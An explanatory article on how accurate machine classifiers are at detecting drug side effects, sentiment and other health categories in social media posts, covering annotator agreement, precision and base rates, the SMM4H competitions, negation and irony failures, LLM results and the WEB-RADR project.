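# Reliability of text classifiers on health posts and patient messages

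## How these classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. In health, the writing is usually a social media post or a patient's message to a clinic, and the category is something like "reports a side effect", "the writer is pregnant", "shows signs of depression" or "mentions suicide". Researchers, companies and clinics use classifiers because there is far more text than anyone could read. Much of the research concerns drug safety. Regulators and manufacturers want to learn of adverse drug events (ADEs), the harmful or unwanted effects that people attribute to a drug, but most patients never file an official report. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 studies that look for ADEs in posts, 78% of which used Twitter (now X),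 alone or with other platforms.

### From keywords to labels

In most projects, someone collects posts with a keyword search, and people label a sample by hand. Developers then train a model on part of that sample, or write instructions for a large language model (LLM), a general text model that can classify without task-specific training. They test the classifier on labelled posts they kept back, then run it on the unlabelled posts.

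Rashid, White and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, collected Reddit posts about weight gain in pregnancy to sort by emotional tone. Their first 29 search phrases, which relied on clinical language, found fewer than 100 posts. An LLM suggested everyday wording such as "pregnancy pounds", and with 144 phrases the search found 714 posts, of which the researchers judged 600 relevant. Two experts read 210 of these and marked each as positive, neutral or negative, and a third expert reviewed the posts on which they disagreed. That left 200 posts with a majority label. Researchers score classifiers against a set of human labels like this one, called a gold standard.

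During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs on labelled examples come close to the labels. More than 60% of the approaches that Guellil and colleagues reviewed start from BERT or related language models, which have already learned general patterns from large amounts of text. With an LLM, a few sentences of instructions can replace the training. Rashid and colleagues told Gemini-3-Flash, a low-cost Google model, that the post concerned weight gain in pregnancy and asked for one of three words in reply. They used 40 labelled posts to choose the wording of the instructions, set aside 10 as possible examples to include, and kept 150 for the test. The test needs separate posts because instructions chosen for doing well on certain posts will look better on those posts than on new ones.

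A classifier's test results may not show how well it will do on the rest of the data, which can differ from the text it was tested on. The researchers who classified Reddit posts also ran their models on the comments under those posts, which no one had labelled. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-OSS, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, agreed on 92.3% of 400 unlabelled posts but only 46.3% of 1,500 comments, so at least one of them was wrong on more than half of the comments.

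The keyword search is itself a crude classifier, and its errors mostly go uncounted. Yu and Vydiswaran (2022), in *An Assessment of Mentions of Adverse Drug Events on Social Media*, began with 28.8 million tweets, kept the 34,536 that contained a name from a list of 4,888 drugs, and ran a classifier that flagged 1,544. They then removed 603 of these because "caffeine" mostly meant coffee and "vitamin" could mean almost any supplement. They could see these errors, but not the tweets the search missed, such as those that described a side effect but misspelled the drug in a way the list didn't include.

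### Agreement between annotators

Gold-standard labels are judgements, and careful readers differ. The usual measure of how well they agree is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. The two Reddit experts chose the same label for 59.0% of the posts. Their kappa was 0.344, which implies that they would have agreed on about 38% by chance, since (0.590 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) ≈ 0.34. Whether a tweet reports a side effect is a more concrete question, and Yu and Vydiswaran give a kappa of 0.82 for one widely used set of tweets. *SemClinBr*, a paper on Portuguese clinical notes, repeats with some scepticism a rule of thumb from computational linguistics that 0.8 and above is good and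 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable.

Agreement can be low even when experts label carefully. In one Reddit post, the writer celebrated a reassuring glucose test but was distressed about her weight. One expert labeled the post positive and the other negative, and it is hard to say that either was wrong.

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although annotator agreement is often described as a ceiling on machine performance. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* took roughly this ceiling as its main hypothesis. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected evidence against it from real systems, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation how a model can exceed it. Two artificial annotators applied the same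 underlying rule with a lot of random variation. They agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, yet a model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35. The random errors had no pattern to learn, so the model learned the underlying rule. Annotator agreement still predicted the model's score, with a correlation of 0.48 across simulations.

Poor agreement between annotators makes a classifier's score harder to interpret. Gemini-3-Flash departed from the gold standard on 52 of the 150 Reddit test posts, and 29 of those 52 were among the 63 posts on which the two experts had disagreed. Its error rate was therefore 46% on disputed posts and 26% on the others. On a disputed post, an "error" may match the label chosen by the expert who was outvoted. The researchers had also removed ten posts on which three experts gave three different labels, so the test was slightly easier than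 classifying unfiltered Reddit posts. Readers of other studies often cannot tell what the annotators had agreed to count, since Guellil and colleagues found comprehensive annotation guidelines in only 12% of the papers they reviewed.

### Four counts and the measures built on them

Suppose a classifier looks for side effects in 1,000 posts, 20 of which mention one according to the gold standard. These figures are invented but not unusual.

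| | Side effect | No side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 true positives | 49 false positives | 67 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (18 of 20, or 90%). Specificity is the share of other posts that it correctly leaves unflagged (931 of 980, or 95%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged posts that belong in the category (18 of 67, or 27%). Recall and specificity are calculated from the columns, which group posts by their true category, and nobody knows that category when the program is in use. Precision is calculated from the row of flagged posts, so it is the measure that applies to someone who receives a flagged post or whose own post is flagged.

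Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these errors. The classifier in the table is right 94.9% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 is 0.41, closer to the low precision than to the high recall. With several classes or languages, macro F1 is the simple average of their F1 scores, while weighted F1 counts larger classes more heavily.

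Methodologists disagree about F1. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) recommend it over accuracy when the condition is uncommon, because a large number of true negatives cannot inflate it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined 32 measures and found that only F1 failed both of their criteria, because an incorrect model can score higher on it than the correct one, and because it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of each error. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Swapping the labels in the table, so that the task is to find posts without a side effect, raises F1 from 0.41 to 0.97 with no change in the program. F1 is better than accuracy for a rough comparison of models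 on the same posts, but it gives false alarms and missed cases equal weight, although they are almost never equally serious in medicine.

Most classifiers give each text a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but usually lets in more false ones. In *DeepADEMiner*, Magge, Tutubalina and colleagues (2021) lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.15 to miss fewer side-effect tweets. *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments* describes the opposite choice, using hand-written rules that reached a precision of 97.6% on comments about diet and metabolism but missed more than 40% of the comments they were meant to find.

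### Why precision falls when the category is rare

The base rate is how common a category is in the text that a classifier will actually meet. Its effect on precision follows from the table. Of all posts, a share equal to the base rate belongs in the category, and the classifier flags a fraction of those equal to its recall. True positives therefore make up recall × base rate of the whole. The remaining posts are a share of 1 − base rate, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 − specificity of them. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged:

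precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Here is the same classifier, with its recall of 90% and specificity of 95%, on 100,000 posts at three base rates:

| Base rate | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

To reach a precision of even 50% in the bottom row with the same recall, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.91%.

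Studies of medical devices have the same problem. Klontzas and colleagues describe a program, cleared for sale in Europe and the United States, that detects blood clots in the lungs on scans with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. Approval studies commonly use a prevalence of around 50%, partly to keep sample sizes manageable, and at that prevalence about 5% of the program's alarms would be false.

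Tweets that report a side effect are rare even after a keyword search. According to Magge and colleagues, among tweets that mention a drug, those without a side effect outnumber those with one by between 10 to 1 and 50 to 1. Their system finds tweets that report a side effect, picks out the words that describe it, and matches them to a preferred term in MedDRA, the dictionary of medical events that drug regulators use. They tested it on sets with different proportions of positive tweets. Precision was 0.41 when 7% of the tweets were positive, 0.30 at 5%, and 0.21 at 2%, while recall fell only from 0.29 to 0.25. On an existing test set in which 84% of the tweets contained a side effect, the same design had scored 0.52 for precision and 0.49 for recall. The researchers warned that such unrealistic data gives "a false sense" of performance. Newer models than these can have better recall and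 specificity, but the formula applies to them as well.

A classifier's scores can also drop because the posts differ between datasets. Yu and Vydiswaran tested one model on three sets of tweets in which about 9%, 4.1% and 1.9% reported side effects. Precision fell from 0.59 to 0.48 to 0.33, as expected when the base rate falls. Recall also fell, from 0.68 to 0.54 to 0.48, which a change in base rate alone cannot cause. The posts were different too, and in the third set three quarters of the tweets contained no drug name from the model's list. That set came from a separate project, and testing on data that other people gathered and labelled independently of the training data is called external validation.

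A keyword filter, like a balanced test set, can make a classifier look better than it is. Only about one in 830 of the tweets that Yu and Vydiswaran started with named a drug. Dropping the rest greatly raises the base rate, so precision measured after the filter does not carry over to a product that classifies every tweet.

### A label on a post and a label on a person

A post can mention a side effect that its writer has not had. *NRC-Canada at SMM4H Shared Task* (2018), which describes an early entry in a competition on health tweets, lists some of the ways this happens: the writer may deny the effect, only expect it ("I bet I'll be running to the bathroom all night"), or be passing on a press release. People also use drug names as metaphors, as in calling physics "higher level maths on steroids". Correctly detecting a mention of a side effect is therefore not a reliable guide to the writer's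 own experience, which is why the same competition had a separate task on whether the person tweeting had taken the drug. Rashid and colleagues similarly caution that their labels describe the tone of a post and are not objective statements of how its author feels.

False positives also accumulate when a system flags a person if any one of their posts is flagged. If specificity is 95% per post and errors are independent, someone who writes 20 irrelevant posts has a 64% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). The errors won't be quite independent, since one person's posts resemble each other, but the risk still rises with the number of posts.

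This matters more for sensitive categories, which concern someone's health, pregnancy or state of mind and can hurt that person if revealed or wrongly assigned. Other people may judge them or treat them differently, and the information is hard to take back once it is out. Rashid and colleagues chose Reddit partly because its pseudonyms make it easier to disclose such things. People who write there about their weight in pregnancy have chosen an audience, but a label can reach people outside it. That can harm them even when the label is correct, and precision and recall don't measure this harm.

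### Counting, finding and acting

How bad an error is depends on what happens after the flag. Someone who wants a total, such as the number of posts about a drug that mention nausea, can live with many individual mistakes provided they cancel out. At its best threshold, the tweet classifier inside the system of Magge and colleagues had a precision and a recall of about 0.63 each. When the two are equal, false positives and false negatives are equal in number, so the count of flagged tweets is right even though more than a third of them don't belong. The error to worry about here is a lopsided one, especially if it changes between the months or groups under comparison. In the 1,000-post table the classifier flags 67 posts where there are 20 true cases, an overcount of more than three times. If recall and specificity are known, some algebra repairs this:

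estimated base rate = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the table, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%, which is correct. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the result considerably. If specificity on the new posts were really 94%, the classifier would flag about 77 posts and the same calculation would give 3.2%. Rashid and colleagues had reason to refuse to use their model's output to estimate how common negative posts are. In a second labelled sample of 106 posts, Gemini-3-Flash classified 85 as negative, while the experts classified 58 as negative.

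When a classifier is used to find posts for a person to read, a false negative is the worse error, because nobody will read the posts it leaves out. A false positive only takes up some of a reader's time. In that same sample of 106, the model caught 56 of the 58 negative posts, but a reader would still have had to go through 80% of the sample. Screening can be more worthwhile when the category is rare, even if precision is very low. At a base rate of 0.1%, 98% of the posts flagged by the classifier in the earlier table are false positives, but it cuts the number to read from 100,000 to 5,085 and keeps 90 of the 100 relevant posts. Whether that is good enough depends on how many readers there are and whether they stay alert after fifty false alarms in a row.

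When a system acts on an individual with no one checking, a false positive usually matters most because the mistake directly affects the person. A miss can be worse when the action takes few resources, does no harm if wrong and is valuable if right. Van Calster and colleagues compare the two errors explicitly for women with an ovarian tumour. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the estimated probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. The threshold depends on a judgement about harm that doctors and patients have to make. Using it also requires calibration, meaning that among cases to which a model gives a 10% probability, about one in ten really has the condition.

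The same reasoning applies to the table of 1,000 posts, which has 18 true positives and 49 false positives. If a false alarm does one ninth as much harm as a found case does good, the net benefit is 18 − 49/9, equivalent to finding about 12.6 cases with no false alarms. If the harm and the good are equal, the net benefit is 18 − 49 = −31, and it would be better not to use the classifier.

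## Shared tests for finding drug side effects in posts

Two side-effect classifiers are hard to compare when each team has collected and labelled its own posts. Social Media Mining for Health (SMM4H), a yearly competition whose eleventh edition took place in 2026, gives every team the same posts. The organisers release labelled posts for training and a smaller labelled set on which teams can check their progress. They then release test posts without labels, and teams have five days to upload predictions to a website that scores them automatically. Xu, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the 9th Social Media Mining for Health Applications (#SMM4H)* that, in a task on social anxiety, the organisers added 600 decoy posts, which did not count towards the score, to the 600 real test posts to stop teams from cheating by labelling them by hand.

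### From a post to a standard term

Suppose someone writes this invented post, "third night on zoloft, staring at the ceiling at 4am with a mouth like sandpaper". A program first decides whether the post reports a side effect (classification). If so, it marks the words that describe one (extraction), here "staring at the ceiling at 4am" and "a mouth like sandpaper". It then matches each phrase to a MedDRA preferred term (normalisation), in this case Insomnia and Dry mouth. Normalisation lets researchers count reports of the same side effect together even when people describe it differently. One system in the review by Guellil and colleagues had 25,463 terms to choose from.

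Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If a program wrongly classifies the post as reporting no side effect, it never marks the words that describe one, and if it marks only "ceiling", it is unlikely to match them to the term Insomnia. If each of the three steps were right on 80% of what reached it, only about half of the side effects (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) would be matched to the right term.

The marked words alone don't always determine the right term either. In the examples that Guellil and colleagues give, "sleep" belongs under Sleeplessness because the writer is lying awake on ciprofloxacin, while "sleeping" belongs under Sleepiness because another writer sleeps too much on quetiapine. They also match "stomach is a cement mixer" to Stomach perforation. That seems doubtful, because a perforation is a hole in the stomach wall and a surgical emergency, and the writer was more likely complaining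 of churning or cramps. A program trained on a gold standard with a few labels like that could learn to report emergencies that didn't happen.

### The 2024 competition

In 2024 the organisers asked teams to find the words describing each side effect and match them to standard medical terms. The test set had 11,799 English tweets, of which 915 (7.8%) reported at least one side effect. Those tweets contained 1,232 side effects, and by design 22% of these did not appear in the labelled data that teams received. Regulators already know about the common side effects of common drugs, so a system that finds only the side effects in its training data is of limited use to them.

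Eleven teams submitted predictions. The baseline was DeepADEMiner, the three-step system that Magge and colleagues had published in 2021. These are the F1 scores of the top two teams, the baseline, and a team called TLab that used LLMs for extraction and normalisation:

| System | Extraction | Normalisation | Normalisation, unseen side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCB (winner) | 0.521 | 0.536 | 0.494 |
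| zongxiong | 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.492 |
| Baseline | 0.481 | 0.439 | 0.323 |
| TLab | 0.392 | 0.359 | 0.363 |

If the winner's precision and recall were about equal, it found a little over half of the side effects, and nearly half of the terms it reported were wrong. Its score for terms is slightly higher than its score for words, probably because a system can mark a phrase one word too long and still match it to the right term. Only two teams beat the three-year-old baseline at extraction, and both also beat it at normalisation.

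The systems differed more clearly on the unseen side effects. The baseline's score fell by more than a quarter on these, and the winner's fell by less than a tenth. Two teams scored zero. One of them, BIT@UA, used a classifier as its last step to choose among terms, and such a classifier cannot output a term that was absent from its training data.

Six teams used LLMs, with mixed results. Xu and colleagues report that asking an LLM directly for the side effects, with a few examples in the instructions, worked less well than training BERT-style models on the labelled tweets. The winning team instead used two LLMs, GLM-4 and GPT-3.5, to reword side effects and write synthetic tweets that expressed them in new ways, then trained several BERT-style models on the enlarged set. This may be why its performance dropped so little on unseen side effects, although the overview doesn't isolate the cause.

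### More languages in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition was renamed #SMM4H-HeaRD to include other "health real-world data". Its side-effect task was simpler than before but covered a wider range of text. Teams only had to decide whether a post reported a side effect, and the posts were in German, French, Russian or English, from platforms that included X and patient forums. *Multilingual and Monolingual Adverse Event Classification using Transformers* (Caron, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.633, above both the mean and the median of the teams. The competition drew 57 registered teams across its six tasks that year, according to *Overview of the 10th Social Media Mining for Health (# SMM4H)* (Klein, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025).

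In 2026 the organisers added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi, though teams had no training posts in Farsi. Das, Aich and Chowdhury (2026), in *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026*, reached a macro F1 of 0.609, compared with a competition mean of 0.547 and median of 0.580. A few weak entries probably pulled the mean below the median. Interest had also grown. Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)* that 110 teams registered for eight tasks.

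The scores of 0.536, 0.633 and 0.609 come from different tests, so they don't show progress followed by a small setback. The first measures how well a system finds the right MedDRA terms in English tweets, while the other two measure a yes-or-no decision on different sets of languages. Where a score is averaged over languages, Farsi counts as much as English, and a poor result in one language can pull down the average despite good results in several others.

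Scores may also differ between languages because some have more labelled text than others. *Team Yseop at #SMM4H 2024* (Gupta, 2024) reports scores of 0.583 in Japanese and 0.413 in French on a task that involved marking drugs, disorders and body functions. The organisers had supplied 392 Japanese documents for training but only four French ones, which they had machine-translated from German posts.

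Caron trained XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual model whose design dates from 2020, and so did Das and colleagues. Their scores show what a well-tuned older model can do on these posts, but the LLMs of late 2026 may score higher.

### Why narrow tasks score higher

In the same 2025 competition, Caron scored 0.951 for detecting side effects and vaccine failures in Reddit posts about the shingles vaccine. Scores were similar on other narrow tasks. Liang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CareLab at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2025*, came first with 0.958 on news articles about food safety. In 2024, the best score for finding people's stated ages was 0.970, and the best for finding tweets that reported a child's medical disorder was 0.956.

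Some of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. In the task on children's disorders, 31% of the tweets belonged in the category, against 7.8% in the side-effect task of the same year. The same classifier, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, would have an F1 of 0.72 at the lower base rate and 0.89 at the higher one.

A system for a single vaccine also needs a smaller vocabulary, because the vaccine has only a handful of names and a fairly short list of common complaints, while a general system must handle any drug that people mention and any side effect it might cause. News articles are also easier to process than tweets because journalists spell most words correctly and write full sentences.

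A narrow topic does not guarantee a high score, however. The 2024 task on social anxiety used English posts from a single Reddit forum. Systems had to decide whether an outdoor place had a good, bad or neutral effect on the writer, or whether the post was not about a real outdoor place. The best macro F1 was 0.692. Two of the four categories were rare, at 7% and 10% of posts, which would lower the score. The task also required a judgement about how the writer felt. The annotators' kappa was 0.72, compared with at least 0.94 for stated ages in Reddit posts, where there is less to interpret because people usually give their age outright. A score of 0.95 on shingles-vaccine posts is therefore weak evidence about how the same method would do on posts about antidepressants.

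### Side effects that people deny or only suspect

The overall score doesn't show which posts a classifier gets wrong, so some researchers have built tests around particular kinds of wording. Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues tested three leading extraction systems on negation in *NADE* (2021) and found all of them fragile. Their larger benchmark, SNAX, published in *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media* (2022), includes tweets that deny a side effect, such as "Metoprolol is NOT known to cause hypokalemia", and tweets that only raise the possibility of one.

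Scaboro and colleagues filtered SMM4H tweets for words such as "not" and "possible", read about 4,000 of them, and kept those that all four annotators agreed on. Their test set has 73 tweets that deny a side effect, 73 that speculate about one, 200 that report one and 194 ordinary tweets without one. EnDR-BERT, the most accurate of the four models they tried, marked an average of 60.6 false side effects in the denials, 46.2 in the speculative tweets and 45.0 in the ordinary ones. That is 0.83 per denial, 0.63 per speculative tweet and 0.23 per ordinary tweet. The researchers describe speculation as causing about as much trouble as ordinary tweets, but that comparison doesn't account for the much larger number of ordinary tweets.

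They tried two remedies. One was to add 478 training tweets, which volunteers had made by rewriting real reports as denials or speculation. The other was to run separate programs that mark the negated or speculative part of a sentence, and to discard any side effect that overlaps it. The results for EnDR-BERT were:

| Version | False marks, denials | False marks, speculation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
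|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.6 | 46.2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Extra training tweets | 15.4 | 22.0 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Separate detectors | 22.6 | 5.8 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Both | 5.8 | 3.4 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The separate detectors removed many false marks but also a lot of true ones. One likely reason is that people often describe real side effects with words like "not". In one tweet from the same data, a person taking quetiapine complains "i'm not sleeping", and a program that discards whatever follows "not" will discard the insomnia. People also hedge about real side effects, as in "I think these pills are making me dizzy". The extra training tweets did less damage because the model could learn from whole sentences which uses of "not" to ignore.

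Scaboro and colleagues argue that missed reports matter little when counting side effects across many posts, because a program that misses "no sleep" will probably catch "sleepless night" from someone else. False reports, they add, waste the time of the experts who read the output. They consider missed reports unacceptable when the text is one patient's record. The argument is convincing for insomnia but weaker for a rare reaction that only three people describe, since there may be no fourth person to make up for a missed report.

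Denials and speculation are uncommon, so a classifier can misread them and still score well overall. MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, checked 1,000 random tweets from a similar collection and found one negated side effect, while 1.1% of the tweets were speculative. But denials and speculation may not be spread evenly across drugs. One SNAX tweet repeats the news that the US drug regulator is investigating a possible link between saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, and heart failure. If thousands of people share a story like that, a classifier could show a sudden rise in side effect reports for the drug under investigation, even though no new patient has reported one.

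### The illness mistaken for the side effect

People usually name a drug and a symptom together because the drug is meant to treat the symptom. "I started sertraline because I can't sleep" and "I can't sleep since I started sertraline" share most of their words, but only the second reports a side effect. Scaboro and colleagues list one tweet as containing no side effect, in which the writer has seen so much Tamiflu lately that they aren't surprised by shivering and aches. Those are symptoms of flu, which Tamiflu treats.

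MacPhail and colleagues tested whether classifiers can tell the difference. They wrote 99 sentence templates with blanks for a drug and a symptom, and filled them in to make 11,265 test sentences. They then ran two models they had trained on SMM4H tweets, BioRedditBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. On ordinary held-out tweets the two were practically identical, with F1 scores of 0.698 and 0.700. The templates gave a different picture:

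| Type of sentence | Correct answer | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux." | No side effect | 92% | 94% |
| "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia." | Side effect | 60% | 41% |
| "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft." | Side effect | 48% | 25% |
| Weight loss that the writer wanted | No side effect | 7.5% | 5.8% |

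Both models did well on plain denials, perhaps because their training data included 246 artificially negated tweets. They did much worse when a sentence contained a negative word but still reported a side effect, which suggests that they had partly learned to treat negative words as a sign of no side effect. When the symptom began before the person took the drug, as in "Before taking cymbalta, I experienced Insomnia", they correctly ruled out a side effect in 54% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the phrasing, compared with 97.5% for ordinary tweets without a side effect.

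Both models wrongly flagged nearly all descriptions of welcome effects, such as weight loss that someone on an antidepressant is happy about, although the annotators of the training tweets had not counted such effects as adverse. The models may have had almost no examples to learn from, since only one of the 1,000 sampled tweets described a welcome effect. Cheerful wording alone barely changed recall. The models detected 72% and 68% of mild side effects that people reported in a good mood, about the same as on ordinary tweets.

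These percentages may be unreliable because template sentences can sound stilted, and every example of an unwelcome weight change contained the word "problem", which the models could have used as a clue. The test shows that two models with the same F1 can fail on different people's posts, but it doesn't measure how often these failures occur on real posts.

### Slang, irony and things left unsaid

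CodaLab's *SMM4H 2021* warned entrants that automated systems often do worse on social media because of creative phrases, misspellings, and idiomatic, ambiguous or sarcastic wording. A misspelling alone can hide what a post is about. One writer in the SNAX data complains that the arthritis drug Humira has more "see effects" than reliefs. Others use slang that a medical dictionary won't contain, such as "knackered when i wake", which Guellil and colleagues match to "Groggy on awakening".

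Irony is harder because the literal wording can mislead. Someone who writes "thanks prednisone, the oven needed cleaning at 3am anyway" is reporting insomnia, but the post expresses thanks and mentions a chore without naming a symptom. Classifying it correctly requires knowing that people don't normally clean ovens at that hour and that prednisone, a steroid, can keep them awake. Extracting the side effect also requires choosing which words to mark, and two careful annotators might well choose different ones.

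### Results with large language models

In the evidence that Guellil and colleagues collected on SMM4H tweets, a version of ChatGPT with extra training on the task scored 0.75 in a 2024 study, below the 0.80 of RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller model. This is not encouraging, because LLMs might be expected to handle such posts better, as they were trained on far more informal writing than any set of labelled tweets contains.

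Newer results are better, but they come from other data. *Adverse Drug Reaction Detection on Social Media Based on Large Language Models* (2026) covers two sets of posts: CADEC, a collection of reviews from the forum AskAPatient, and the tweets in a collection called TwiMed. The researchers had GPT-4o write out the reasoning behind each label in the training posts. They then trained LLaMA3-8B, a small LLM from Meta, to produce the reasoning before its answer. For a cheaper method, they grouped unlabelled posts by meaning, picked a typical one from each group, and gave GPT-4o five of these with reasoning and labels written by hand. The F1 scores were:

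| Method | CADEC | TwiMed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, instructions only | 0.779 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.805 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o, five examples with reasoning | 0.873 | 0.828 |
| KnowCAGE, the best earlier system | 0.904 | 0.844 |
| LLaMA3-8B, trained with reasoning | 0.927 | 0.861 |

Five well-chosen examples provided much of the benefit of a full training set, which is useful to anyone who cannot pay for thousands of labels, but training still gave the best scores. Adding written reasoning to the training data raised scores by only about one percentage point over LLaMA3-8B trained on the labels alone, which reached 0.918 and 0.852. Both versions did worse on tweets picked for being noisy or logically ambiguous than on the full set of tweets, but the version trained with reasoning lost less.

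These scores are not comparable with the scores of 0.5 to 0.6 in the SMM4H competitions. According to figures in the review by Guellil and colleagues, annotators marked about 6,300 side effects in CADEC's 1,253 posts, an average of five per post, while fewer than one in twelve of the 2024 test tweets contained any. The researchers also trained and tested their models on parts of the same collection. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well the LLMs of late 2026 would do on the competition's tweets.

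### Different definitions of a side effect

Scores differ partly because the datasets label side effects differently. In the SMM4H tweets, a symptom counts if the writer connects it with the drug, unless the effect is welcome. In the 2026 experiments with TwiMed, a tweet counted if annotators had marked any relation in it as a negative outcome. A classifier trained under one definition will be scored as wrong on some posts under the other, even if it applies its own definition correctly to every post.

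Written annotation guidelines would let other researchers see such differences, but Guellil and colleagues found that only 12% of the 100 studies had comprehensive ones. The situation is probably somewhat better than that figure implies, because many of the studies reused SMM4H data, for which the organisers had already set rules. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) also criticises the lack of guidelines, which makes it difficult to judge whether the annotation could be reproduced. In one project in the review, which labelled official reports of vaccine side effects, agreement between annotators rose from 69% to 86% after the team refined its guidelines.

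Guellil and colleagues limited their review to English-language papers found by searching Google Scholar for particular phrases in titles, which may partly explain why just 5% of the studies used posts in other languages. The F1 scores in their tables differ widely. A 2021 system that matched tweets to MedDRA terms scored 0.22, while a 2024 system that extracted side effects with BERT-style models reached 0.98 in one test. Because the tasks and labels also differ, the highest score doesn't identify the best method. The tables also include a recogniser that scored only 0.26 on tweets labelled independently by WEB-RADR, a European drug-safety project.

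## WEB-RADR: a European trial of side-effect monitoring on Twitter and Facebook

The score of 0.26 comes from WEB-RADR, a project that ran from September 2014 to December 2017. In it, European drug regulators, pharmaceutical companies and academics investigated whether social media posts could reveal a drug's risks earlier than official reports do. The partners also built a phone app through which patients could report side effects to their national regulator, according to WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report*. For the project's main test, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues retrieved 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts written between March 2012 and March 2015 (*Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, 2018). That was too many for people to read, so the project depended on programs to identify the drug and the side effect in each post.

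### From a tweet to a drug and a side effect

An official report names the suspected drug and the adverse event separately, which makes reports easy to count. Gattepaille, Hedfors Vidlin and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Evaluation of Adverse Event Recognition Systems in Twitter*, built a recogniser to get the same two items out of tweets. They used 138,885 tweets that Epidemico, a health data company, had labelled by hand, and kept back 13,732 of them for testing. Each tweet goes through four stages:

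1. A relevance filter, based on a method for catching spam email, gives the tweet a score between 0 and 1 according to how much its words resemble those of known side-effect tweets. It discards tweets that don't score above 0.7.
2. A drug recogniser looks for names from WHODrug, an international dictionary of medicines. The researchers took out ambiguous brand names such as "Today".
3. An event recogniser looks for phrases from MedDRA and from past reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of official side-effect reports. It also runs 124 small classifiers, one for each of 124 common MedDRA terms.
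4. A relation classifier considers every combination of a drug and an event in the tweet and decides whether the event is a side effect of that drug.

The researchers counted a pair as correct only if both the drug and the event were right, but for the event they accepted a neighbouring MedDRA term from the same group.

### An independent set of tweets

The project also needed tweets collected independently of Epidemico's. For *Adverse Events in Twitter* (2020), Dietrich, Gattepaille and colleagues chose six drugs made by the project's partner companies: methylphenidate (for attention deficit disorder), zolpidem (insomnia), levetiracetam (epilepsy), insulin glargine (diabetes), terbinafine (fungal infections) and sorafenib (cancer). A search for 880 names and misspellings found 5.6 million tweets. About 80% were duplicates or near-duplicates, including one cluster of around 11,000, mostly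 retweets. The researchers drew a random sample of 57,473 from the rest.

Two teams of nine drug-safety experts were supposed to read all of these separately, but the work took too long. After 15,195 tweets, they had found only five that reported a side effect among the 5,987 that Epidemico's relevance filter scored below 0.3. The researchers therefore labelled all 24,311 tweets with scores below 0.3 as negative. At the same rate, about 20 of them would report a side effect. Labelling them negative makes the filter look slightly better than it is in any later test, because those 20 don't count as misses.

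The teams read the other 33,162 tweets. They agreed that 507 reported a side effect and disagreed on 1,315. Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.42, about half the 0.82 that annotators reached on the SMM4H tweets. Experienced MedDRA coders then reviewed the disputed tweets and some of the others. The finished set has 1,056 side-effect tweets (1.8%), which contain 1,396 drug-event pairs.

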